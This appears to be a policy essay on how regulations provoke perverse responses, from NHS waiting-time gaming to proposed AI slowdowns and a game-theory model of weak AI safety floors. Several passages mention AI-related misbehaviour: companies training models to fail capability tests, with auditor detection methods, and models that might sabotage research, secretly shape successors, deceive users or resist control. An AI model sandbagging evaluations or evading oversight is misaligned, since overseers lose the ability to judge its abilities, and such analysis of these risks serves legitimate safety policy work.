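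The rebound a study finds also depends on whether it looks at a free improvement in technology or an actual policy. A law that requires efficient but more expensive cars leaves buyers with less money for other things, which reduces the rebound. The rebound is also partly a benefit. A family that spends its savings on a warmer house uses more energy, which adds to *b*, but is more comfortable, which reduces *C*.

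### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In 2000 a patient in England could wait 18 months for a planned operation. The government lowered the maximum wait to 12 months in 2003, six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. Under a system people called "targets and terror", the government also published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust and imposed strong sanctions on the managers of trusts that did badly.

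Some hospitals and ambulance services cheated to meet their targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes ambulance services that altered their records to meet an eight-minute target. An eye hospital in Bristol saw new patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost vision over two years. Emergency departments had a target to deal with patients within four hours. The King's Fund, a health research charity, noted that 66 per cent of the emergency patients admitted to a ward left the department in the last ten minutes before the deadline. The press also reported that patients were held in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start.

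But waiting times really did fall. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the policy. *Do Waiting time targets work?*, the University of Bristol's summary of the project, reports that English waits fell relative to Scottish ones, including waits already short enough to meet the target. If hospitals had simply moved long-waiting patients ahead of everyone else, these short waits should have become longer.

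Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for harmful side effects of the four-hour target, using data from all 155 hospital trusts. Waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harms that critics had suggested. Later work by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, first published in 2018, found that the target distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to admit more patients and treat them more intensively. Some of the rush before the deadline was probably gaming, but deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14 per cent, apparently because they were treated sooner.

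Planned operations pose the most serious challenge. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues, who found that official waits fell drastically between 2006 and 2009 but total waiting time in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer on tests and consultations before joining the official list. On that measure, the offset ratio for those years would be close to one, though the study doesn't establish that hospitals delayed patients on purpose. The 18-week limit counts from the family doctor's referral, which makes it harder to shorten official waits by delaying patients before they join the list.

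Nobody has calculated a single offset ratio for the whole system, and doing so would mean weighing months of waiting against lost eyesight. Gwyn Bevan, who had helped to document the cheating, still argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that the targets were worthwhile.

### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People remember policies that backfire better than policies that lose a fifth of their benefit, because backfires make better stories and lecture examples. For example, they remember the story of Delhi's cobra bounty, which may not be true, much better than an efficient refrigerator that saved slightly less electricity than expected.

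Differences in publicity can make backfires seem much more common than they are. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 policies and 20 of them backfire. If half of the backfires become well known, but only one in 200 of the other policies does, the public hears of ten backfires and about five other policies. About two-thirds of the well-known policies backfired, compared with 2 per cent of all policies.

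Careful studies have a milder version of the same problem. Lueck and Michael wrote that "anecdotes abound" about early logging, but systematic studies were rare. They chose the woodpecker partly because its protection was contentious and expensive for landowners and because cutting trees reliably keeps it away. This was a reasonable choice, since large effects are easiest to measure, but it makes the woodpecker a poor guide to the average protected species.

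A focus on perverse incentives can also distract from larger, duller failures. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the scheme the Russian plants belonged to may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. The undeserved credits for waste gas equal only about a twentieth of that. A much bigger problem was that governments gave credits to projects that companies would have carried out anyway. Companies didn't have to change their behaviour to collect those credits, so there was no perverse response to report.

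There is also a bias in the other direction, because gaming that leaves no records doesn't get into the literature. Researchers caught the Russian plants because the plants had to file monitoring reports, and the early loggers because the Forest Service surveys the same plots every few years. This matters for a ban on AI development, where the most worrying response is work that nobody knows about.

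### What the backfires had in common

The Russian plants could make more of what the scheme paid them to destroy, and each extra tonne earned far more than it cost. The rat hunters of Hanoi were in the same position. A driver with an efficient car is in a different position, because driving further still takes time and fuel, and there are only so many places to go. Hospital managers were in between. They could falsify waiting times, but they could also meet the target by treating patients sooner, and many did.

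A ban on training large AI systems is less vulnerable to this kind of failure because it pays nobody by the unit. But if a government compensated companies for each dangerous project they cancelled, companies could plan projects just to cancel them. Paying informers raises a similar worry, because some might create the offences they report.

The loggers could instead act before the rule applied to them. The same thing happened faster in North Carolina in 1999, after state regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as in a normal year. Lueck and Michael's follow-up offers a comparison with the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the Endangered Species Act protects the northern spotted owl. Timber companies there didn't own the land, so they couldn't decide to cut early, and logging fell.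 An AI law that takes effect 18 months after it passes gives developers the same chance to act early as the landowners had, and a cap on new training runs wouldn't affect systems they had finished in the meantime.

Weak checking made the Russian case worse. Under that scheme the host country could approve its own projects, and 97 per cent of all credits had no international oversight. The plants' outside auditor, Bureau Veritas Certification, raised no objection even when the plants reported burning more gas than they had produced.

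### Evidence for a harm that has never happened

Researchers could count tonnes of gas, acres of pine and hours of waiting, and compare them with an earlier year, another country or a forest without woodpeckers. Even so, estimates of the effect of HFC-23 credits range from a substantial cut in emissions to a substantial rise. With AI, observers could count some of the responses to a ban, such as chips that go missing or researchers who move abroad, but not the catastrophes it prevented. The cases can therefore help with parts of *b* but provide almost no evidence about *a*.

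The averages may not carry over to AI either. If a tenth of landowners cut their trees early, the rest of the forest still stands, and the harm to woodpeckers is roughly proportional. But a single laboratory that ignores a ban could cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent. An offset ratio of 0.2 across many small polluters is therefore weak evidence about a handful of AI companies. Arms-control treaties are a closer comparison in this respect, because they also try to prevent something that must not happen even once.

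Regulators also had time to learn from their mistakes. The woodpecker rules drove some owners to cut their forests for several years before the government eased the rules, and the rules for HFC-23 credits in developing countries went through at least five revisions. Those mistakes did harm, but the next version of the policy could still do some good. Drafters of an AI ban might also be able to revise it if they notice evasion early, such as companies moving abroad, but not if the first sign of failure is the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

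## How would AI developers and rival states respond to a halt?

Nobody has yet forced AI developers to stop, so there are no records of evasion like those from the Russian chemical plants or the pine forests of North Carolina. The best evidence comes from people who designed slowdown rules and then looked for ways around them, and from earlier bans and arms treaties.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposed one of the most detailed sets of rules. It came from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. The group's staff drafted the proposals in about a week, after AI employees published their open letter, and described them as tentative.

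### Rules for slowing American developers

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government would require companies to use their compute only for external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, and to leave any spare compute idle. The group sees this as a stopgap until officials have something better ready.

A longer-lasting rule would reserve at least 70 per cent of each company's compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a November successor to these proposals, gives the example of an unrestricted company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable.

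Alternatively, the government could bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This lag would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging research or secretly shaping its successor could do so. The August proposals recommended choosing between the compute shares and the lag. In November, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, thought combining them would be best if politics allowed, because a compute cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later.

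The most ambitious option is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below, say, 1 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal rule if officials can run it well. But it depends more on judgement than measurement, so companies could more easily dispute the result.

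### Acting before the rule starts, and stockpiling during a pause

A company that expects a ban in 18 months has a reason to start its largest training run now. It can buy chips early, take staff off slower projects, and cut short safety tests that would delay the run. In 1999, landowners in North Carolina similarly rushed to develop wetlands after the state proposed stricter limits on draining them.

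Suppose the company would normally make 18 months of progress before the ban, but manages 22 by rushing. The ban then freezes its models four months further along, but still far behind where several more years of unrestricted work would have taken them. The rush makes the ban counterproductive only if those four months take the company past a dangerous level that the ban would otherwise have kept it from reaching, or if the skipped tests would have caught something terrible.

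The obvious countermeasure is to give little notice. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation and improve the rules during the pause. A legislature could also apply the ban to any model trained after the bill's publication, as tax authorities sometimes backdate a change so nobody can act on the announcement. The nine-month lag already provides some of this protection, because a company that rushed to finish a model just before the deadline would still have to wait nine months to use it in research.

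During a pause, a company could stockpile training data to use when the pause ends. Developers train models partly on text and worked solutions that other models have written, and a company could keep producing this material even if training were illegal. The AI Futures Project lists this among the biggest pitfalls of its 100 per cent rule, along with engineers continuing to make models cheaper to run.

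Requiring the compute to serve outside customers makes stockpiling harder, but a company could still get around the rule. It could sell access to a friendly contractor, who would count as a customer while having the model attempt thousands of programming problems, grading the answers, and selling the graded set back. The company could also save customers' conversations and train on them later.

The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. Auditors with roughly the access of a senior employee would check compliance. If the penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might replace the audits. The promises would have to outlast the pause, because a company could stockpile data during it and break a promise about training only when it later trained on that data. Even a company that did this undetected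 would recover only part of the time it had lost, because it would still have to train the new model.

### Passing off capability work as safety research

If a company must spend a quarter of its compute on safety, it will want to classify as safety work as much of its ordinary research as it can. Often it wouldn't have to lie, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The company also knows far more about its research than a regulator does.

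The AI Futures Project proposes checking whether the company has published the work instead of whether the work is safety research. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost but have to share the results with every competitor. Auditors would have a much easier job because they would only have to check that the code and results were public.

The group concedes that a company that has to publish everything may keep its best code and newest methods out of its safety experiments, which would then reveal less about the systems that matter. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of 5 per cent, a share small enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability work. Companies could keep some details secret, such as a model's architecture, and ask auditors for further exceptions. The minimum would rise towards 25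 per cent if the rule produced enough safety work and not too much capability work.

Even honest safety research would make models somewhat more capable. The AI Futures Project assumed in its modelling that the 25 per cent of compute reserved for safety would speed up capability as much as spending an extra 5 per cent on it directly. For Larsen and Dean's example company, the rule would cut capability research from 64 per cent of compute to 5, and the spillover would raise that to the equivalent of 10, undoing about 8 per cent of the cut. Relabelling capability research as safety research on a large scale could undo far more. Foreign developers would also have access to the published results.

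*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study rules like these. It found that committing a fixed share of compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe was 75 per cent at full speed. Taking compute from customers for early safety research reduced it to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. A company that relabelled its capability work as safety research would lose that benefit and bring the danger sooner.

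Larsen and Dean would instead count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This removes most of the reward for relabelling, but gives companies a reason to avoid useful safety research that also makes their models more capable, because it would use up their allowance.

### Staying under thresholds and failing tests on purpose

Some laws apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can stay just below the threshold and compensate by improving its algorithms, doing more training of a kind the law doesn't count, or giving the finished model more time to work on each answer. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance each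 year, a model trained just under a fixed limit in 2029 will match one trained with four times as much compute in 2027.

A cap on the share of compute avoids this cliff edge, since the size of any single training run doesn't matter. But a company that doubles its stock of chips can double its research while keeping it at 5 per cent of its compute. It can also have a partner do the research on chips that don't appear in its accounts. Dean and Larsen (2026) warn, both in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and in the fuller version of the proposal on its own website, that outside compute and misclassified work could distort a company's figures without anyone explicitly deceiving the auditor.

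They propose that each company log every job on its chips, publish the totals, and have an independent auditor verify them. They admit that the basic version isn't strong enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have much more reason to cheat, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capability research might really be using 21 per cent.

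Regulators could instead measure what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter "z" has infinite perplexity, the worst possible score, because it assigns zero probability to words that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that stopped training its models to predict the next word and trained them on a related task instead, because the company might have a good reason.

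A company could also train its model to do badly on official tests of AI research ability, so the regulator doesn't tighten the limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this. They would give the model some extra training on research tasks and see whether its score jumped, since a model hiding an ability should need much less training than one that has to learn it. Automated auditors could also search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to fail. Some test questions would be private, so companies couldn't prepare for them.

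Cheating on tests is more worrying than staying just under a compute limit, because it can hide that a company already has a dangerous model. Cheating doesn't make that model more dangerous than it would have been without the tests, unless officials drop some other precaution because they trust the score.

### Moving effort to whatever the rule leaves free

A company can keep improving its models without breaking the rules if they restrict only one way of doing so. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, while other research continued. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that such a delay would push back dangerous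 capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5 per cent of the six weeks, though he suspected that this estimate was slightly too low.

Lifland estimates much longer delays from restricting the use of new models in research. A wait of 60 to 90 days before using each new model in AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that what a rule restricts can matter more than how long it lasts.

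The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with SALT I, the arms-control deal they signed in May 1972. Part of it froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, such as silos and submarine tubes, for five years. Each side could count the other's silos fairly well by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, and the deal didn't limit those. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. Both stayed largely within the launcher limits while adding thousands of warheads. Henry Kissinger, who led much of the negotiation, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about where multiple warheads would lead.

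The American programme was older than SALT I, so the agreement can't be blamed for all of those warheads. Only the warheads that the two countries added because of the launcher limits count as a perverse response, and nobody knows how many there were. The other half of the deal restricted missile defences, which removed one of the original reasons for having so many warheads. Later treaties closed the gap. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited missiles with multiple warheads, and START I, signed in 1991, limited the warheads themselves.

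Larsen, Lifland and Westover similarly support a perplexity limit as a standard that companies could extend later. They think it would be incomplete, because further training of existing models might already be enough to automate AI research. The nuclear powers took 19 years to get from counting launchers to limiting warheads. AI developers who expect to automate their own research within a few years have less time to extend a perplexity limit.

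### Compute overhang

A pause can also create a compute overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that could let developers undo the delay once the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of progress after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. In the other, developers quickly catch up with the old trend.

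Suppose that a pause lasts from January 2027 to January 2029, and that without it developers would build a dangerous system in January 2030, after three years of normal progress. The table shows both models and a case halfway between them.

| Missed progress recovered at once | Jump in January 2029 | Dangerous system arrives | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old rate resumes) | None | January 2032 | 2 years |
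| Half | 1 year's progress | January 2031 | 1 year |
| All (old trend resumes) | 2 years' progress | January 2030 | None |

Even with a full catch-up, the dangerous system doesn't arrive any earlier than it would have without a pause. The harm is that developers jump straight from the models of early 2027 to models two years better, and nobody has had time to study the ones in between or get used to them. If the dangerous level were only 18 months of progress away, developers would pass it without warning on the day the pause ended, six months later than they would have without a pause.

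Whether the jump outweighs the extra time depends on how people use the pause. AI Impacts thinks time is worth more close to the dangerous level, when researchers have better models to study and governments can see what is coming more clearly. But safety researchers would have had two years to work on the models of 2027. Larsen, Lifland and Westover make the same comparison, and point out that a limit that lasts, or that governments relax gradually, may never release the overhang.

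AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two models. Developers learn from each system how to build the next, so a huge training run goes better if they did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Sales also pay for research, and a pause on releasing better systems would reduce sales. Progress is therefore unlikely to recover fully after a complete stop.

An overhang is more plausible if the pause covers only the largest training runs. Researchers would keep improving algorithms, chipmakers would keep improving chips, and customers would keep paying for both. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add that someone could leak or steal the unused algorithms, which would help other developers before the pause ended. They think almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, a company under a compute cap could switch its chips back to research, and a company under a nine-month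 lag would have several better models waiting for use.

The best countermeasure is to avoid ending the limit suddenly. A limit could disappear overnight if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a breakthrough abroad frightens the government into lifting it. A ceiling that rises a little each quarter leaves less held-back progress for developers to release all at once. This is one reason why Leicht, a critic of pauses, is more open to controlling the speed of development (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). He thinks stopping AI and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

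### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs were common, some should have appeared in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for them in a database of 135 entries, mostly tracking the cost and output of a technology over time, and in 21 case studies of sudden technical progress. The researcher looked through several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back towards the trend because of better inputs, but found no good example.

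The nearest match was the land-speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when factories switched to production for the Second World War. One new record followed in 1947, but significant progress didn't resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963, a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Speeds rose very fast for two years but never quite reached the old trend, and then progress stopped again.

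Progress in fibre-optic cables followed a curve much more like the one people fear, with a pause and then a full catch-up. But the pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three technical improvements at once. Prohibition looked like a promising test case because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient. However, the researcher couldn't find figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

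AI Impacts offers several reasons why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the ban a year later with strict guidelines. A ban also scares off investors and students, who may not come back. And AI companies buy so many of the most advanced chips that a pause would slow chip development too, whereas a pause in car racing didn't slow the development of jet engines.

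This result calls for caution because the search could have produced it either if pauses don't create overhangs or if clean pauses hardly ever happen. AI Impacts didn't count how many of the technologies had a pause with an outside cause, and in its other article it doubts that any great historical analogue exists. If there were only a few such pauses, finding one partial match among them is not especially reassuring.

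Some of the explanations also depend on the ban being severe. Under the 70 per cent rule, developers would still run models for customers, so they would keep buying new chips and attracting investment. The argument that governments rarely lift a ban in full is stronger. The search is decent evidence against treating a full catch-up as the normal result. AI Impacts concludes no more than that from it, and calls an overhang plausible and worth considering.

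### Moving abroad and falling behind China

A developer who dislikes a national ban could leave the country. Leaving is difficult for a frontier company, because it needs enormous data centres and the American government could refuse to let it export the chips. The greater worry is that developers already abroad will take the lead.

A halt in the United States alone would therefore have a time limit. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American ones. They use American algorithms and "distil" American models, meaning that they train their own models on the American models' answers. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less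 to copy or steal.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, an American halt would at first slow China too, but the effect would fade as Chinese models got closer to the American ones and had less left to learn from them.

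In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months is worth little if a spy can steal it overnight, and that slowing down would give companies time to improve their security. On this view, the lead that matters is in compute, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. The United States could give up some of its lead to work on safety and still keep pace with China.

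This argument for slowing down doesn't apply well to a complete halt, since a company that does no research doesn't benefit from being able to do it faster. It also depends on China continuing to have trouble getting advanced chips.

Those chip restrictions are a large part of why China rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in a September essay. He called for coordination with China and continued limits on selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, ABC News reported. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry took it as proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

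Chinese commentators also doubted that calls for a slowdown were sincere. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, on American AI companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The Global Times, which published the remark, has its own reasons to promote this view, but a Chinese official deciding whether to stop would have to take seriously the possibility that Ma is right. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to compute.

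The package China rejected included measures against China, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to an equal offer. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November sequel. Lifland would go further, with an approach no one has tried. The United States would pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

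### Secret programmes

A government can also sign a treaty and break it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it and was one of its three official custodians. At about the same time, it began greatly expanding its own programme and set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons based on plague, smallpox and anthrax.

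The disguise worked because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

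The treaty gave Soviet officials a reason to hide this programme, and secrecy made accidents worse. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat patients without anyone telling them what had escaped. But the programme was already decades old when the treaty was signed, and the Soviet Union might have expanded it anyway.

A secret AI programme would have a similar disguise, since a data centre that serves customers can also train models. But it would otherwise be harder to hide, because it would need a great many chips from a few manufacturers and as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside companies could enforce a domestic rule, but that a treaty would need checks built into the hardware, because a government can tamper with its own data centres and supply chains. Inspectors would also have to find any "dark compute" (chips that a country never declared), which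 is easier to count before a treaty than after one.

### Which responses could reverse a halt?

Most of the ways American companies could evade a halt would only shorten the delay it causes. A company that stockpiles data or relabels its research, for example, might cut a two-year delay to one year. With poor enforcement, evasion could make a halt almost useless, but the halt would be counterproductive only if evasion made the work itself much more dangerous, as moving it to a hidden site might.

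An overhang could undo the effect of a halt if the limit ended suddenly, developers could quickly make up most of the progress they had missed, and people had used the time badly. A pause also lets weaker companies catch up with the leaders, so more companies would be racing when it ended, each with less room to be careful.

Rival states could also turn a halt's reduction in risk into an increase. Suppose that, without a halt, an American company would be the first to build a dangerous system, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. After a year's halt, the chance would be 10 per cent if an American company were still first, but 30 per cent if a less careful foreign developer overtook it. The halt would then reduce the risk as long as the probability of being overtaken was below 50 per cent. If the foreign developer's chance of catastrophe were 60 per cent, that limit would fall to 20 per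 cent. If it were no higher than the American company's original 20 per cent, the halt could not raise the risk.

Amodei fears authoritarian states building powerful AI first partly because of what they would do with AI that worked exactly as they wanted. Depending on how bad that would be, it is either another drawback of the halt or a catastrophe in its own right. In both cases, the risk is greatest if the United States stops alone for longer than its lead lasts. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them.

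## Can a weak rule be worse than a strict one?

A mild rule can have perverse effects even if every company obeys it. In one mathematical model of AI regulation, a low safety standard makes products less safe than no standard at all, while a higher one makes them safer. A legislator might still choose a mild rule over a halt because it costs companies less and so gives them less reason to evade it.

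### A developer and a specialist

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) is about AI products that two companies develop in turn. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer later gave the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. A large AI company makes a general-purpose model, and a medical software company adapts it for clinics. Both can work on making the product safe.

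In the model, the general developer moves first and brings the product to a safety level β₀. The specialist then raises it to a final level β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the two companies earn revenue of *r* for each unit of final safety. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so every extra unit costs more than the last. The payoffs are:

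developer's payoff = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are how expensive safety work is for each company. If either company drops out, there is no product and both get nothing.

Suppose *r* is 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1. The specialist moves last, so we work out its choice first. Each unit of safety earns the specialist 2, and adding *x* units costs *x*², so it does best by adding exactly 1 unit, however safe the product already is. The developer can predict this and faces the same revenue and costs, so it also contributes 1 unit. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

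### A safety floor for the specialist

Now suppose a regulator bars the specialist from selling anything with a safety level below 1.8. The product already complies, at level 2, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Without the rule, the specialist would still add only 1 unit, and the product would end up at level 1. Under the rule, the specialist has to bring the product to 1.8 or give up the business.

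Doing all the work costs the specialist 1.8², or 3.24, and its share of the revenue is 3.6, leaving a profit of 0.36. That is much less than 3 but better than nothing. The developer can therefore stop doing safety work and still collect 3.6, up from 3. Both companies have obeyed the law, and final safety has fallen from 2 to 1.8.

A developer who does no safety work earns 2 for each unit of the floor, so doing none is worthwhile only if the floor is above 1.5. A lower floor changes nothing. Any floor between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety, and the worst is one just above 1.5, which cuts it by a quarter. If the floor is 2.2, the developer has to do about 0.1 units of safety work to stop the specialist from quitting, and final safety rises to 2.2. The table shows the results for several rules.

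| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Floor of 2.2 for the specialist | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Floor of 4 for the specialist | 1.17 | 4 | 6.63 | 0 |
| Floor of 2 for the developer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Floors of 2 for the developer and 4 for the specialist | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

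The developer neglects safety almost as badly under a floor of 2.2 as under one of 1.8. The higher floor still works because it requires more safety than the companies were already providing. In the earlier test, a floor of 1.8 has an *a* of zero because it wouldn't improve anything even if the developer carried on as before. Any harmful response therefore makes it backfire. The paper calls a floor "weak" if it is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without it.

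Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor for the specialist backfires. The range of harmful floors is narrower if the developer's share is small. In the example, if the developer got a tenth of the revenue, only floors between 1.9 and 2 would do harm.

In the paper's fuller model, the companies can also invest in performance, which, like safety, costs money and attracts customers. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak floors still backfire in this model if the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The rule could also backfire in simulations where the companies could renegotiate their revenue split after hearing about it.

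A floor for the developer alone never backfires in the model. In the example, a floor of 2 for the developer raises final safety to 3, because the specialist still adds its usual unit. But the developer pays for all the extra work and gets only half the extra revenue. It would quit if its floor were above about 2.7, so this kind of rule can't raise final safety beyond about 3.7.

### Why both companies might want a stricter rule

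In the last row of the table, where the floor is 2 for the developer and 4 for the specialist, each company does twice as much safety work as before, yet both earn 4 instead of 3.

The companies couldn't get this result with an informal promise. Once the developer had done its 2 units, the specialist would earn 4 by keeping its word and adding 2 more, but 5 by adding only 1. The developer would then earn 2, less than it gets with no deal, so it wouldn't do the extra work in the first place. A law that binds both companies, which Laufer and colleagues call a commitment device, solves this problem. They proved that slightly raising both companies' safety levels by law benefits both, whatever the revenue split. This may not hold when the model also includes performance, if safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, because the market then already rewards companies for improving the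 two together.

They suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. But a developer who lobbies for strict safety rules may simply want its customers to do the safety work. In the same model, a floor of 4 for the specialist alone makes the product just as safe as floors for both, but the developer earns 6.63 and the specialist earns nothing. The developer would earn the most in this example, 6.75, from a floor of 4.5 for the specialist alone.

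### What the model leaves out

Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". It mostly deals with one developer and one specialist, and leaves open how competition among several developers or specialists would change the results. A developer that sold the same AI model to many specialists, some in unregulated fields, would lose revenue from the unregulated ones if it neglected safety.

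The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. That is reasonable for medical software, since a clinic will pay more for a product that doesn't invent drug doses, but less reasonable for catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe would hit people whether or not they had bought the product. Where customers pay nothing for safety, companies in the model provide none without a rule, so a minimum standard can't reduce it. This kind of backfire therefore matters most for harms the market already partly prevents. Real developers do some work on catastrophic risk for other reasons, such as their own survival, and they might do less of it if a law made someone else responsible.

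The model doesn't include catastrophes, so we can't convert a fall in safety from 2 to 1.8 into a probability of extinction. It also treats a unit of safety from the specialist as a perfect substitute for one from the developer. As Laufer points out, a company that adapts an AI model can't easily find the weaknesses it inherits. If the developer's AI might deceive its users or resist control, a medical software company probably couldn't fix that however much it spent. In that case, a rule that led the developer to neglect safety could do more harm than the model implies. A sufficiently dangerous system might also cause a disaster inside the developer's data centre, before any specialist received it.

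Assuming that penalties are severe enough to stop anyone breaking the rules also favours strict rules. In the example, a specialist under the floor of 1.8 could gain 0.64 by ignoring the rule and adding only 1 unit. Under the floor of 2.2 it could gain about 1.2, and under a floor of 4 about 3.3. A stricter rule therefore needs heavier fines or better inspection. If the regulator also sets a floor of 2 for the developer, the specialist's gain from cheating on its own floor of 4 falls to 1, because the developer has already done half the work. Floors for both companies are therefore easier to enforce than an equally strict floor for the specialist alone.

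### Compute limits in a race

The other main results concern developers racing each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources, such as compute, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the company's chance of winning, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe.

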